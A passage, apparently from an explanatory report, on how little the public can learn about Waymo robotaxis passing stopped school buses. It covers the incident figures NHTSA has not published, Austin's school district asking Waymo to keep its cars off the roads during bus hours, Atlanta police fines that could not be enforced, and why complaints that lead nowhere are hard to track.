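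Readers therefore know that "a majority" of incidents came after the update, but not whether that means 16 out of 30 or 160 out of 300. A parent in Austin also cannot tell whether the district's cameras caught most of the incidents or only a few. NHTSA has the figures and can still investigate, so the secrecy mostly affects school districts, journalists and researchers who want to check the agency's conclusions or decide where to look next.

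Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this information private. Details of how a car detects a bus could help competitors, and exact times and places could identify passengers. Those reasons are much weaker for national totals of incidents and of encounters with stopped buses. Publishing the number of incidents that Waymo first learned about from the public would also show how often the company learns something new from outside reports, which the sequence of events cannot show.

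### Reports that led to no visible change

Austin's school district asked Waymo several times to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. The district had video of 19 violations and the support of its own lawyers and police, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. A resident with a single video would be unlikely to have more success.

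Atlanta police sent Waymo six notices with fines of $1,000 each. But when an officer sees a driverless car commit a violation, police have no effective way to ticket it, because the city's courts cannot process the citation. Under a May 2025 policy, the officer writes a report instead. A lawyer quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution doubted that a $1,000 fine would make much difference to the company.

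Reports that lead to nothing are usually harder to find than successful ones, because journalists rarely return to a complaint that nobody answered and cities seldom publish what happened after each one. Austin's dashboard counts complaints about robotaxis but not the repairs that followed. The successful cases are therefore a poor guide to how likely a typical report is to change anything. A city could get a better estimate by picking 100 old complaints at random and asking the operator what it did about each.
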